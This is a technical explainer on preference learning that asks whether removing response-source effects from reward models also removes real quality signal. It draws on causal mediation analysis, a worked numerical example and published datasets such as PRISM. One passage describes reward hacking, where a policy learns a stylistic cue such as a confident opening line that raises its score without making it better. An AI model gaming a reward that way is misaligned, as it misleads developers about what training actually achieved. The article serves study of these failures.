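# When correcting for response source removes real quality signal in preference learning

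## Preference data, reward models and the models that write the responses

Preference learning trains language models on comparisons. A person or another language model reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A reward model learns from many such choices to give any response a numerical score, which developers use to train further models or to select among their outputs. The responses usually come from language models, often several of unequal ability. A response's source, meaning the model that wrote it, affects both its style and its quality. Correcting the scores for source may therefore remove a bias, or it may remove the difference in quality that the reward model was supposed to learn.

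Suppose a strong model and a weak one answer the same 1,000 prompts, and human raters prefer the strong model's answer 760 times. An engineer trains a reward model on choices like these and finds that it gives the strong model's answers a higher average score. This difference in averages is the source gap. The engineer suspects that some of the gap comes from style, because the strong model writes longer answers with headings and a confident opening line. Subtracting each model's mean score from the scores of its own responses would close the gap, but it would also rate the two models roughly equally, even though the raters preferred the strong model's answers about three-quarters of the time.

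### From choices to scores

The raw material is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Most reward models fit such pairs with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that gives every item a score and makes the chance of a win depend on the difference between two scores. In the notation of Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, slightly simplified, a response A with score r(A) beats a response B with probability

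P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the strong model's answer scores 3.00 and the weak model's scores 1.85, the difference is 1.15 and the probability that the strong model's answer is preferred is 0.76. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change this probability, because the formula uses only the difference.

To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and response into one number. They then train the whole network to lower the loss −log P(chosen beats rejected), averaged over all pairs. With the scores above, the loss is 0.28 if the rater chose the strong model's answer and about 1.43 if the rater chose the weak model's. Each choice of the weak model's answer pulls the two scores together more strongly than each choice of the strong model's answer pushes them apart,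 and over many pairs these effects balance. If a reward model could detect only the source of a response, they would balance in the engineer's data at a gap of log(760/240), or about 1.15. The loss function produces a gap between sources whenever raters favour one over another, so a gap need not mean that training went wrong.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, put whole language models on the same kind of scale. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where a visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes before learning their names. The site first published Elo ratings and later switched to Bradley-Terry coefficients. It had gathered over 3 million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). A lead of d Elo points corresponds to an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so the engineer's 76% is a lead of 200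 points.

### What developers do with a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty that keeps the policy close to the original model. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the original model's. Under the ideal policy, each response's probability is its original probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A smaller β therefore makes the same reward gap matter more. If two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1.15, the ideal policy prefers the higher-scoring one by about 3 to 1 at β = 1 and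 by about 99,000 to 1 at β = 0.1.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) seeks the same solution without a separate reward model. It applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the policy itself, and the implied reward of a response is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the policy's probability of writing it. DPO has no separate score to subtract from, so a correction for source has to act on the pairs or on the loss. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n responses and the system returns the one with the highest score, without training the policy.

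These uses determine whether a correction has any effect. Subtracting a constant from the reward of every response from one source leaves the differences within that source unchanged. Best-of-n over a single model's outputs therefore picks the same response, and the constant cancels in the RLHF solution. The subtraction matters when responses from several sources are compared, for example when a developer ranks models by reward, labels new preference pairs, or picks training examples from a mixed pool, as Lambert notes that some pipelines do. Retraining the reward model until its scores carry no information about source has a broader effect, because it changes which features of a text earn reward, and a policy can learn those features regardless of which model it is. If the strong model wins partly because it makes fewer errors, this retraining could reduce the reward for accuracy.

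### Three ways source enters the data

In the most familiar design, several models answer each prompt, as in Chatbot Arena. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) combines this with a second design, in which one model gives all the responses being compared. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider, recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The top-rated model then continued the conversation, and at every later turn the participant rated two new samples from that model.

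PRISM thus contains between-source comparisons in the first turn and within-source comparisons afterwards. Kirk and colleagues report that two responses from the same model are more similar in style and content, and closer in rating, than two from different models. Most pairs are still between-source. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, count about 57,900 pairs in some 27,200 turns. Later turns can supply only one pair each, at most about 19,200 in total, so at least two thirds of the pairs come from the first turn. A model that loses the first turn also drops out of the conversation, so the within-source pairs come disproportionately from models that participants liked.

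A model's source gap in PRISM also varies with the type of conversation. The open model zephyr-7b ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects and did poorly when participants could ask about anything, while claude-2 showed the reverse. OpenAI's GPT models ranked well below their standing in Chatbot Arena, which Kirk and colleagues suggest different prompts, participants and incentives may explain. An engineer who estimates a model's advantage on one dataset and subtracts it on another may therefore subtract the wrong amount.

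In another design, a rule assigns the labels. Lambert describes the preference data used to train two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, in which every chosen response comes from Qwen 3 32B and every rejected one from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. Because the source determines the label in every pair, correcting for source would remove all the information in the labels.

At the opposite extreme, a single model writes every response in the dataset. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) released Community Alignment, a set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct write all the candidate responses in order to get more variety. When they sampled 21 models on everyday English prompts, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values,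 a range that matched only 41% of the human preferences they had surveyed. Asking one model for several responses "that represent diverse values" produced a wider range of values than sampling all 21 independently, and models trained on the resulting pairs learned the minority preferences far better.

When one model writes all the responses, there is no source gap, and subtracting a source mean changes no comparison. A smaller version of the problem remains, because the instruction given to the model can have the effect that source has elsewhere. In the first turn, three candidates come from the request for diverse values and the fourth from an ordinary instruction to answer briefly but fully. In the survey that preceded the dataset, Zhang and colleagues showed participants a default Llama answer beside three hand-curated ones. American participants picked the default 61% of the time and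 Indian participants 35%, against 25% by chance. A reward model trained only on responses from one model also gets no comparisons between a stronger model's answer and a weaker one's.

Some collections keep the two kinds of comparison separate. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, has one set of 16,038 human preferences over responses from 20 models and another of 2,555 prompts, each with 32 sampled responses that have verifiable correctness labels. Only four models wrote the responses in the second set, so many of its comparisons must be between responses from the same model.

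### Recognising a source without its name

None of these designs requires the reward model to see the name of a source, and the name is hardly necessary because a classifier can reliably identify the source from the text. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to five chat models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each model and tested it on 1,000 more. Its accuracy was 97.1%, compared with 20% for random guessing. They then altered the texts in various ways and trained a new classifier on each version.

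| What the classifier received | Correct source |
|---|---|
| Original response | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with the words masked | 73.1% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

The formatting row shows that surface features reveal much about the source. Headings, bullet points and bold type are enough to identify which model wrote a response in nearly three out of four cases. Sun and colleagues infer from the paraphrases that the models also differ in what they say. When they asked a language model to describe the differences, it described ChatGPT's answers as detailed and in-depth and Claude's as concise and direct. Either trait might count as quality or as a habit, depending on the prompt.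 The inference from the paraphrases is limited, because the paraphrasing model may have kept the order and relative length of the original, which are arguably style too.

Limiting the length or formatting of responses does little to hide which model wrote them. With four smaller open models, asking for one paragraph of at most 100 words lowered the accuracy of identifying the source only from 96.3% to 93.0%, and asking for plain text lowered it to 91.4%. PRISM's 50-word cap, which Kirk and colleagues imposed so that length would not sway the ratings, is therefore unlikely to have made its 21 models indistinguishable. Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, accuracy fell to 59.8%, compared with 25% by chance. If the engineer's strong and weak models belong to one family, their responses give the reward model weaker cues about which model wrote them.

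Source signatures can also pass from one model to another through fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one base model twice, once on responses from Llama and once on responses from Gemma, and a classifier told the two resulting models apart 98.9% of the time. A policy trained on a favoured source's text can therefore acquire that source's signature. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) treats such signatures as an established trait of language models and examines whether multimodal systems also have them.

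The classifier in these experiments is a language model with a small output layer on top, which is almost exactly how developers build a reward model. A reward model can therefore detect source too. Whether it does so depends on the training pairs. If the pairs compare responses from different models and one model wins three comparisons in four, recognising that model's prose is an easy way to predict the label. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models trained on PRISM do use such cues.

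### What the engineer has to decide

Evidence suggests that the gaps between reward models' scores for different sources reflect both real differences in quality and bias toward particular sources. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used five reward models to score many language models' answers to 805 prompts, then compared the average scores with Chatbot Arena ratings. All five tended to give higher scores to models with higher Elo ratings, but some models scored far higher than their ratings would predict. Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model already tuned on preference data, sometimes outscored models that human voters rated much higher.

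Suppose the engineer makes the same comparison and finds that the reward model's scores give the strong model 88% of the wins, while the raters gave it 76%. Some of the extra 12 points may be bias, but others may reflect errors in the weak model's answers that the raters missed. Headings and length may also have swayed the raters, so their 76% may not reflect quality alone. Depending on which part of the gap the reward should keep, the engineer could remove the whole gap, keep it as evidence about quality, reduce it to match the raters' 76%, or correct for length and formatting instead of source.

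## When controlling for source helps and when it hurts

To choose among these options, the engineer needs an account of what causes what, such as a causal graph. Each variable in the graph is a point, and an arrow from one to another means that changing the first can change the second. The graph for preference data has five variables: the prompt, the source, the response's quality, its style, and the rater's preference.

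Source has an arrow to quality, because the strong model makes fewer errors, and another to style, because each model has its own typical length, layout and tone. Quality and style both have arrows to preference. Source may also have a direct arrow to preference. For example, raters who can see a model's name may favour a brand they know. A labelling rule can decide every pair by source, as in the Olmo 3 data. A language model judge may favour its own text or that of a closely related model.

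The prompt affects quality, style and preference, and sometimes source as well. It affects source when, for example, a service sends hard questions to its strongest model. PRISM has a weak form of this effect. Kirk and colleagues explain that the site dropped any model that failed or took more than 30 seconds to reply, so a prompt that slowed one model down could change which sources the participant compared.

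The meaning of the direct arrow from source to preference depends on which variables the engineer has measured. Voters in Chatbot Arena don't see the models' names, so source can influence a vote only through the text. But if the engineer records only length and the number of errors, the effects of all other differences between the models' texts, such as tact or well-chosen examples, will look like a direct effect of source. An estimated direct effect can therefore include the effect of unmeasured quality.

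### Source as confounder, quality as mediator

Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, describe three patterns from which analysts can work out the associations in any causal graph:

- In a chain, X → Z → Y, X affects Y through the mediator Z.
- In a fork, X ← Z → Y, the confounder Z causes both X and Y, so they vary together even if neither affects the other.
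- In a collider, X → Z ← Y, both X and Y cause Z.

Controlling for Z means comparing cases that have the same value of Z, or adding Z to a regression. In a chain or a fork, this removes the association that Z produces between X and Y, but in a collider it creates a new association.

Source affects both style and quality, a structure called a fork. The strong model writes long, accurate answers, so long answers in the engineer's data tend to be accurate even if length has no effect on accuracy. Source is therefore a confounder when the engineer asks how much raters like length. Source also affects preference through quality and style, so both are mediators when the engineer asks how much source matters. Source is a mediator only when the question is about something that comes before it, such as the effect of sending hard prompts to the stronger model.

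In a linear model with standardised variables, suppose source (Z) changes length (X) by a and directly changes preference (Y) by b, and length changes preference by c. Regressing Y on X alone gives a slope of c + ab, and including Z gives c, so confounding adds ab to the slope. The term b covers every effect of source on preference that doesn't go through length, including the effect of better answers. Leaving source out therefore attributes part of the effect of the strong model's accuracy to length.

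The back-door criterion generalises this to larger graphs. A back-door path from X to Y begins with an arrow pointing into X. A set of controls satisfies the criterion if it blocks every back-door path and contains nothing that X causes. The back-door paths from length to preference run through source and through the prompt, so the engineer should control for both. Comparing two responses from one model to one prompt controls for both without a regression, because neither differs within the pair. Confounding can remain if something else, such as how much the model reasoned before answering, affects both the length and the quality of its responses.

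Kirk and colleagues ran a regression of this kind on PRISM. Longer responses scored higher, even under the 50-word cap. Enumeration and a closing question also raised the score, while line breaks, reminders that the speaker is an AI and especially refusals lowered it. These features explained only 6% of the variation in scores. Kirk and colleagues recommend that later work on separating style from content add fixed effects for models, participants and conversations. A model fixed effect gives each source its own baseline, which is how a regression adjusts for source. Without it, the estimated effect of length may partly reflect the quality of the models that write more.

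### Good and bad controls

Statisticians have long debated whether to control for a variable that the treatment has changed. In *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable*, Rosenbaum (1984) concluded that no single policy suits every observational study, because adjusting and not adjusting can each bias the estimate. He wrote that adjustment may be advisable when the variable stands in for an unrecorded earlier one, as test scores from the second year of high school can stand in for scores from before high school. It may also be advisable when the groups differ greatly on a variable that the treatment should hardly have changed. In both cases, he wrote, the analyst will typically need to check how far the conclusion depends on assumptions about the treatment's effect on that variable.

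Each circumstance has a counterpart in preference data. If nobody recorded how hard the prompts were, reply length may partly stand in for difficulty. If 60% of the strong model's responses contain code and only 10% of the weak model's do, the two models probably received different prompts, and adjusting for code may make the comparison fairer.

Economists have a stricter rule against "bad controls", which Angrist and Pischke's 2009 textbook, quoted by Cinelli and colleagues, defines as "variables that are themselves outcome variables in the notional experiment at hand". Occupation is a common example in studies of how a degree affects earnings. A degree helps people get office jobs, so comparing graduates with non-graduates only among office workers leaves out part of the degree's effect. It also compares unlike people, because someone who got an office job without a degree is probably unusually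 able. Comparing the strong and weak models only on their correct answers has both problems, because it leaves out the strong model's main advantage and because the weak model's correct answers come disproportionately from easy prompts.

Controlling for a mediator in this way produces what Cinelli and colleagues call overcontrol bias. If source affects preference only through quality, adding quality to the regression reduces the slope on source to zero, however large the real effect is. Controlling for a consequence of quality, such as an automatic checker's verdict, removes part of the effect. If source has a correlation of 0.5 with quality, and quality has a correlation of 0.8 with the verdict, controlling for the verdict leaves 43% of source's total effect, by the formula Cinelli and colleagues give.

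Cinelli and colleagues also show that controlling for a variable that comes after the cause can be harmless, and that controlling for one that comes before it can introduce bias. For example, suppose the month of data collection determines both which models are available and which version of a website participants see. Suppose also that participants' habits influence which version they see and how generously they rate. The version is then a collider, and controlling for it creates a link between source and generosity.

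Prompts, by contrast, need to be controlled for when they influence which source answers, because they can then affect both source and quality and so distort the estimated effect of source. Kirk and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which men ask more about aliens, a topic on which GPT-4 has little information. To reduce this problem, they ranked the models on a balanced subset of 6,669 conversations from 1,246 participants, each of whom had equal numbers of the three conversation types.

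A good control for one question can therefore be a bad control for another. An engineer needs to include quality in the regression to find out whether a judge favours a source beyond what its answers merit, but has to leave it out to find out how much raters gain from having the strong model answer.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Those two questions concern different effects of source, which *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) defines in a way that also holds in nonlinear models. In the table, A is the strong model and B is the weak one. Y(A) is how much the rater would like the response if A wrote it, and Q(A) is the quality it would then have. Y(A, q) is how much the rater would like the response if A wrote it and its quality were q. E is the average over prompts and raters.

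| Effect of source | Definition | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Total | E[Y(A)] − E[Y(B)] | A answers instead of B |
| Controlled direct | E[Y(A, q)] − E[Y(B, q)] | A answers instead of B, with every response fixed at quality q |
| Natural direct | E[Y(A, Q(B))] − E[Y(B)] | A answers instead of B, but each response keeps the quality B would have given it |
| Natural indirect | E[Y(B, Q(A))] − E[Y(B)] | B still answers, but each response gets the quality A would have given it |

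Because quality is the mediator here, the direct effects include everything that bypasses quality, style among them.

Pearl's example of a lawsuit over hiring has the same structure. An applicant's sex may affect qualifications, which affect hiring. A court asks about the direct effect, which is whether the employer would have made the same decision about a person of the other sex with everything else unchanged. Pearl adds that if employers could not learn an applicant's sex, any remaining difference in hiring would come from the indirect effect. Hiding the models' names from raters is only partly like this policy, because the text still reveals the source.

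The controlled and natural direct effects can differ. Suppose raters like headings only in correct answers, only A writes headings, and B's answers to some set of prompts are always wrong. The natural direct effect of source is then zero, because it holds quality at B's level, where headings don't affect ratings. The controlled direct effect is positive when quality is fixed at "correct". An engineer needs the natural effects to explain an observed gap, but the controlled effect to compare only verified correct answers.

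Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that adjusting for the mediator, the most common way to estimate a direct effect, can bias the estimate. They also showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each subject receives both treatments, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. A preference dataset in which both models answer every prompt closely resembles such a trial.

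*Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists the assumptions in Pearl's approach. Here S is source, C is the set of recorded background variables, such as the prompt, and s and s* are any two sources. X ⊥ Y | C means X and Y are statistically independent among cases with the same C.

- C accounts for every common cause of source and preference: Y(s, q) ⊥ S | C.
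- C accounts for every common cause of quality and preference, once source is known: Y(s, q) ⊥ Q | S, C.
- C accounts for every common cause of source and quality: Q(s) ⊥ S | C.
- What the rater would prefer under one source is independent of the quality the response would have under another: Y(s, q) ⊥ Q(s*) | C.

Randomly assigning prompts to models usually satisfies the assumptions about common causes of source. It does not satisfy the assumption about common causes of quality and preference, because quality is not randomly assigned. The last assumption involves two situations that cannot both occur for one response. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* gives a more practical version, which here requires that source not cause anything that affects both quality and preference.

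Length can easily violate that condition. Suppose longer answers contain more of the facts a user needs, and raters also like length for its own sake. Source then causes length, and length affects both quality and preference. If the engineer ignores length, the estimated effect of quality includes the raters' taste for long answers. Controlling for length as an ordinary background variable omits the part of source's effect that runs through length to quality. *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* (2026) describes the same dilemma in a medical study and concludes that the natural effects are generally impossible to determine there. Refusals cause the same problem, because some models refuse more often, a refusal usually lacks the requested content, and raters may also resent being refused.

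Isolating the effect through quality would require a response that has A's length where length affects quality and B's length where length affects preference directly. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) proved in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* that even complete experimental data cannot determine an effect of this kind. The problem arises whenever source affects a variable that lies both on a path the analyst wants to keep and on a path the analyst wants to block.

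Research on social inequality constantly faces this problem. *Causal mediation approaches for understanding pathways to inequalities and policy entry points* notes that socio-economic circumstances affect almost every aspect of life and therefore cause most of the potential confounders. A response's source is at least as pervasive, since it influences every word.

The engineer can still get around the problem in two ways. One is to treat length and quality together as one mediator and estimate the effect of source that passes through neither, without dividing the rest between them. The other is to estimate interventional effects, which *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* contrasts with natural effects. To do this, the engineer gives each response a quality level drawn at random from the other model's distribution, rather than the quality the other model would have achieved on that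 prompt. Interventional effects don't need the last assumption, but they describe a hypothetical intervention and do not divide up the observed gap.

### A worked example

A small example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of correction matters. Let U be a rater's utility for a response, on the same scale as a Bradley-Terry score:

U = Q + 0.3F + 0.2S

Q is quality and F is length in hundreds of words. S is 1 for model A and 0 for model B, so raters give A a bonus of 0.2 whatever it writes. Each model writes half of the responses. A's responses average 0.8 higher in quality and 200 words longer. Within each model, length has a variance of 1 and is independent of quality. The average gap in utility is 0.8 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 = 1.6, so a typical response from A beats a typical one from B 83% of the time.

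Suppose the engineer knows that length and brand shouldn't count. The right correction subtracts 0.3F and 0.2S and leaves a gap of 0.8, so A wins 69% of the time. But the engineer has to estimate the 0.3.

A regression of utility on length alone gives the wrong slope. The variance of length across all responses is 2, with 1 from variation within each model and 1 from the difference between the models' averages. The covariance of utility with length is 1.1, of which 0.6 comes from length's own effect, 0.4 from A's better answers and 0.1 from A's bonus. The slope is therefore 1.1 / 2 = 0.55 instead of 0.3. Subtracting 0.55 for each unit of length reduces the utility gap between the models by 1.1, to 0.5, which gives A 62% of the wins. This correction removes half of the quality gap and only half of the brand bonus.

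The correction also distorts comparisons within a single model. The corrected reward is Q − 0.25F + 0.2S, so when two responses from A are equally good, the one that is 100 words shorter wins 56% of the time. A policy trained on this reward would learn to write responses that are too short.

Adding source to the regression corrects the length slope to 0.3, the amount utility rises per unit of length among responses from one model. The regression also gives a coefficient of 1.0 on source, of which 0.8 comes from quality and 0.2 from the bonus. The engineer should use the 0.3 to correct for length. If the engineer treats the 1.0 as source bias and subtracts it too, that removes the quality gap along with the bonus. Subtracting each model's mean utility from its responses has the same effect.

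| What the engineer subtracts | Remaining gap | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.6 | 83% |
| Length at its true effect, 0.3 per unit | 1.0 | 73% |
| Length at its true effect, and the source bonus | 0.8 | 69% |
| Length at 0.55 per unit, estimated without source | 0.5 | 62% |
| Each source's mean utility | 0 | 50% |

Source adjustment includes source in the regression to estimate the slope on length correctly, and the part of the source gap that length doesn't explain stays in the reward, whereas source removal takes out the whole gap. In the example, removal doesn't even eliminate the length bias, because a response that is 100 words longer than another from the same model still gains 0.3. A policy trained on this reward could still raise its score by writing more.

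Separating the 0.8 from the 0.2 requires a measure of quality, and any noise in that measure leaves some real quality in the apparent bonus. Verhoeven and colleagues face a similar ambiguity in PRISM. They trained a small neural network to predict how well reward models classify each pair, using 84 features per response and metadata such as which model wrote it. The model's identity was the strongest predictor. The reward models did much worse on unseen pairs in which the participant had rejected a response from a generally preferred model, and they tended to prefer the same models that people did. The 84 features describe wording and behaviour, such as complexity, politeness and sycophancy, rather than checked correctness. Identity may therefore be important because it reflects both bias and unmeasured quality, as the 1.0 does here.

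The example also makes two assumptions that may not hold in real data. If quality and length had a covariance of 0.2 within each model, the slope with source in the regression would be 0.5, and adjusting for source would no longer be enough. The confounding can also run in the other direction. If B were the model writing 200 more words, the slope without source would be only 0.05, and the engineer might conclude that raters barely care about length.

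Even when every number is known, quality's share of A's advantage depends on the scale. In utility, A's advantage is 0.8 from quality and 0.8 from everything else about the source. In win rates against a typical B response, where B itself scores 50%, the total effect of source is 33 points. Giving B's response A's quality raises its win rate by 19 points, which is the natural indirect effect. A response from A with B's quality also scores 19 points above B's, which is the direct effect, so the two effects add up to 38. Pearl's general formula resolves the mismatch by subtracting the indirect effect of the reverse change from the direct effect. Reducing the quality of A's response to B's level lowers its win rate by 14 points, so the total is 19 + 14 = 33. Quality therefore accounts for 19 points if the engineer starts from B's response and 14 if they start from A's.

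### Independence of source, and independence given quality

Subtracting means is the simplest form of source removal. A stricter form trains the reward model until the whole distribution of its scores is the same for every source. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, worked out when a requirement like this is appropriate for text classifiers. They start from a variable Z that an analyst thinks should not influence the prediction. If X(z) is the text that would have existed had Z been z, a predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z when

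f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

In one of their examples, a system predicts how helpful readers will find a product review, and changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should not alter the prediction.

If Z is the source, the answers that A and B write to the same prompt are X(A) and X(B), so an invariant reward must score them equally. It would predict that each answer in a between-source pair has a 50% chance of being preferred, no matter how many errors either contained.

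Analysts seldom have both versions of a text, so Veitch and colleagues derived weaker conditions that can be tested on ordinary data. Which condition follows from invariance depends on how the data arose. If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer chooses a star rating and then writes to explain it, an invariant predictor's output is independent of Z among cases with the same label. If the text causes the label, and Z and the label share a common cause but no selection has occurred, the output is independent of Z even without conditioning on the label. Fairness researchers call these conditions equalized odds and demographic parity, respectively. Under equalized odds, an employer selects equally qualified men and women at the same rate, while under demographic parity, the overall selection rates for men and women are the same.

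In preference data the text causes the label, since raters read before they choose. Even so, the theorem supports a reward wholly independent of source only if the reward ought to ignore everything that Z changes. Veitch and colleagues divide a text into a part that Z does not influence, a part that Z influences but that does not affect the label, and a part that Z influences and that does affect the label. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review that is more helpful, and that detail belongs to the last part, as does the strong model's accuracy. An invariant predictor discards this part "even when this information is useful in every domain", and Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to decide which dependencies are spurious.

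The natural alternative is to make the reward independent of source given quality. Equally good responses should then have the same distribution of scores whoever wrote them, but a source that writes better responses may score higher on average. Conditioning on the rater's vote is different because the vote already reflects raters' taste for headings and length, so a reward that is independent of source given the vote could preserve that taste.

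The worked example shows how much the two kinds of independence differ. The right-hand column compares two responses of equal quality, each of typical length for its source.

| Reward | Average gap between sources | Gap between equally good responses |
|---|---|---|
| Raw utility | 1.6 in favour of A | 0.8 in favour of A |
| Quality alone | 0.8 in favour of A | 0 |
| Utility minus each source's mean | 0 | 0.8 in favour of B |

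Raw utility overrates A's responses by 0.8 compared with equally good ones from B. Subtracting each source's mean replaces this with an equal bias in favour of B, whose response now wins 69% of comparisons between equally good responses, because each response is scored relative to its own model's average and B's average is lower. If a reward rises with quality and A's responses are generally better, the reward cannot be independent of source both overall and among equally good responses.

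Veitch and colleagues tested the two conditions by adding a penalty to the training of the language model BERT. The penalty measured how much the distribution of predictions differed between values of Z, either overall or among cases with the same label. In one test, they altered the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews to carry information about an artificial Z. The label in this task causes the text, so in theory the within-label penalty should work better. Changing Z flipped 1.4% of predictions with that penalty and at best 2.8% with the overall penalty, which badly reduced accuracy when it was strong. In a test with real adjectives, again with a label that causes the text, the overall penalty made predictions more sensitive to the change.

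When the researchers predicted helpfulness, where the text causes the label, the overall penalty gave the best results on data with a different association between sentiment and helpfulness. An ordinary classifier did worse than chance once that association reversed far enough. These results are good evidence that the wrong penalty can do harm, but weaker evidence for making rewards independent of source, because the researchers created the association themselves by setting different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews. Much of a source gap may come from real differences between answers, and a penalty that removes the gap would remove those differences too.

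### What happens when the data keep only the winners

The helpfulness result assumed that no selection had occurred, but preference data are often selected. Cinelli and colleagues retell the usual cautionary example, which is about birth weight. Babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with low birth weight, those of smokers die less often. Smoking lowers birth weight, and so do other causes such as birth defects and malnutrition. A small baby whose mother doesn't smoke is more likely to have one of those other causes, which may be more dangerous. Birth weight is a collider, so looking only at small babies creates a misleading association between smoking and survival.

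PRISM's later turns select on a collider in the same way. Only the model that wins the first turn continues the conversation, and winning depends on both the source and how well the prompt and the participant's taste suit that model. Even if prompt and taste are unrelated to source in the first turn, they are related to it among the winners, because a weak model that won probably did so in conversations that suited it.

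Suppose that half of all prompts suit model B. B's answers get an average rating of 70 on those prompts and 50 on the rest, while model A's answers average 75 on both. Over all prompts, A leads by 15 points. Now suppose B wins the first turn on 40% of the prompts that suit it and on 10% of the others. Then 80% of the conversations B continues involve prompts that suit it, and its average rating across all the conversations it continues is 66. A's lead in the later turns is only 9 points, although neither model has changed. Comparing the models separately on each type of prompt restores the 15 points, if someone recorded the type.

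Because of this selection, an engineer who compares ratings across models in PRISM's later turns will probably underestimate the gap between strong and weak sources. Estimating the effect of length from pairs within those turns still benefits from holding the source and the prompt fixed. However, the estimate describes the conversations that each model won, and raters may value length differently in other conversations. Ratings also differ less within these pairs, so each pair may carry less information.

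Keeping only the chosen responses from a preference dataset can create a correlation between quality and style that doesn't exist in the full dataset. Suppose half of all responses are accurate, half are long, and the two properties are unrelated. If raters choose any response that is accurate or long, every short chosen response is accurate, compared with only half of the long ones. An engineer who studied only the chosen responses would conclude that long responses are less accurate, and a correction based on that pattern would wrongly penalise them.

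## The case for removing source information from rewards

A reward is supposed to measure how well a response answers a prompt, regardless of which model wrote it. If a clear, correct answer about tax law deserves a score of 3 when the strong model writes it, an equally clear and correct answer from the weak model deserves a 3 too. On this view, any feature that earns reward only because it reveals the source is a shortcut, and developers should remove it from the reward.

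Supporters of removing source information can accept that source predicts quality. The engineer could predict 76% of the raters' choices from only which model wrote each response. But a reward used for training is also an incentive. Suppose the reward model adds 0.5 for a confident opening line because such lines are typical of the strong model. A policy can learn to write the line much more easily than it can learn to make fewer errors. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a response with the line by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148, relative to an equally good response without it. Soon nearly every response has the line, so it no longer helps predict quality. This is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without improving in the way the developer wanted.

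Source cues can also mislead when a new model appears. A small model fine-tuned on the strong model's answers may pick up its signature without its accuracy, and a capable new model may happen to write like a weak old one. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the accuracy of reward models depends heavily on which models wrote the responses. Llama models, for example, tend to write a few structured reasoning steps, while Qwen models write longer responses. DPO's implicit rewards lost up to 7% of their accuracy on responses from a different policy. Reliance on source cues would cause such losses, although unfamiliar models may also make unfamiliar kinds of errors.

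### What reward models memorise in PRISM

Verhoeven and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that reward models use these cues. They measured counterfactual memorization, which is how much better reward models predict a choice when they have trained on it:

CM = E[p | the pair was in the training data] − E[p | the pair was held out]

Here p is the probability a reward model gives to the participant's actual choice. Suppose a participant preferred a weak model's short reply to a strong model's long one. If reward models trained on this pair give that choice a probability of 0.9, and reward models trained without it give 0.3, then CM is 0.6. Reward models trained only on the other pairs predict the opposite choice, so the models trained on this pair had to memorise it.

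To estimate both averages, the researchers trained 25 reward models based on Llama-3.2-1B, each on a different subset of the data. Each pair was in 20 subsets and absent from five. They kept each participant's pairs together, so a model could not learn a held-out participant's tastes from that person's other choices. They trained each model for three passes through the data, although accuracy on PRISM was highest after one pass, at 65%, and fell to 63% by the end. The extra passes probably made memorisation more visible than it would be in ordinary practice.

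The researchers then used their feature regression to predict performance on seen pairs, performance on held-out pairs, and the difference between the two. They used Shapley values, a game-theory method for sharing out a joint result, to divide each prediction among the features. The table gives the average size of each group's contribution in PRISM.

| Feature group | Seen pairs | Held-out pairs | Memorisation |
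|---|---|---|---|
| Which models wrote the responses | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| How strongly the participant preferred one | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusals and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

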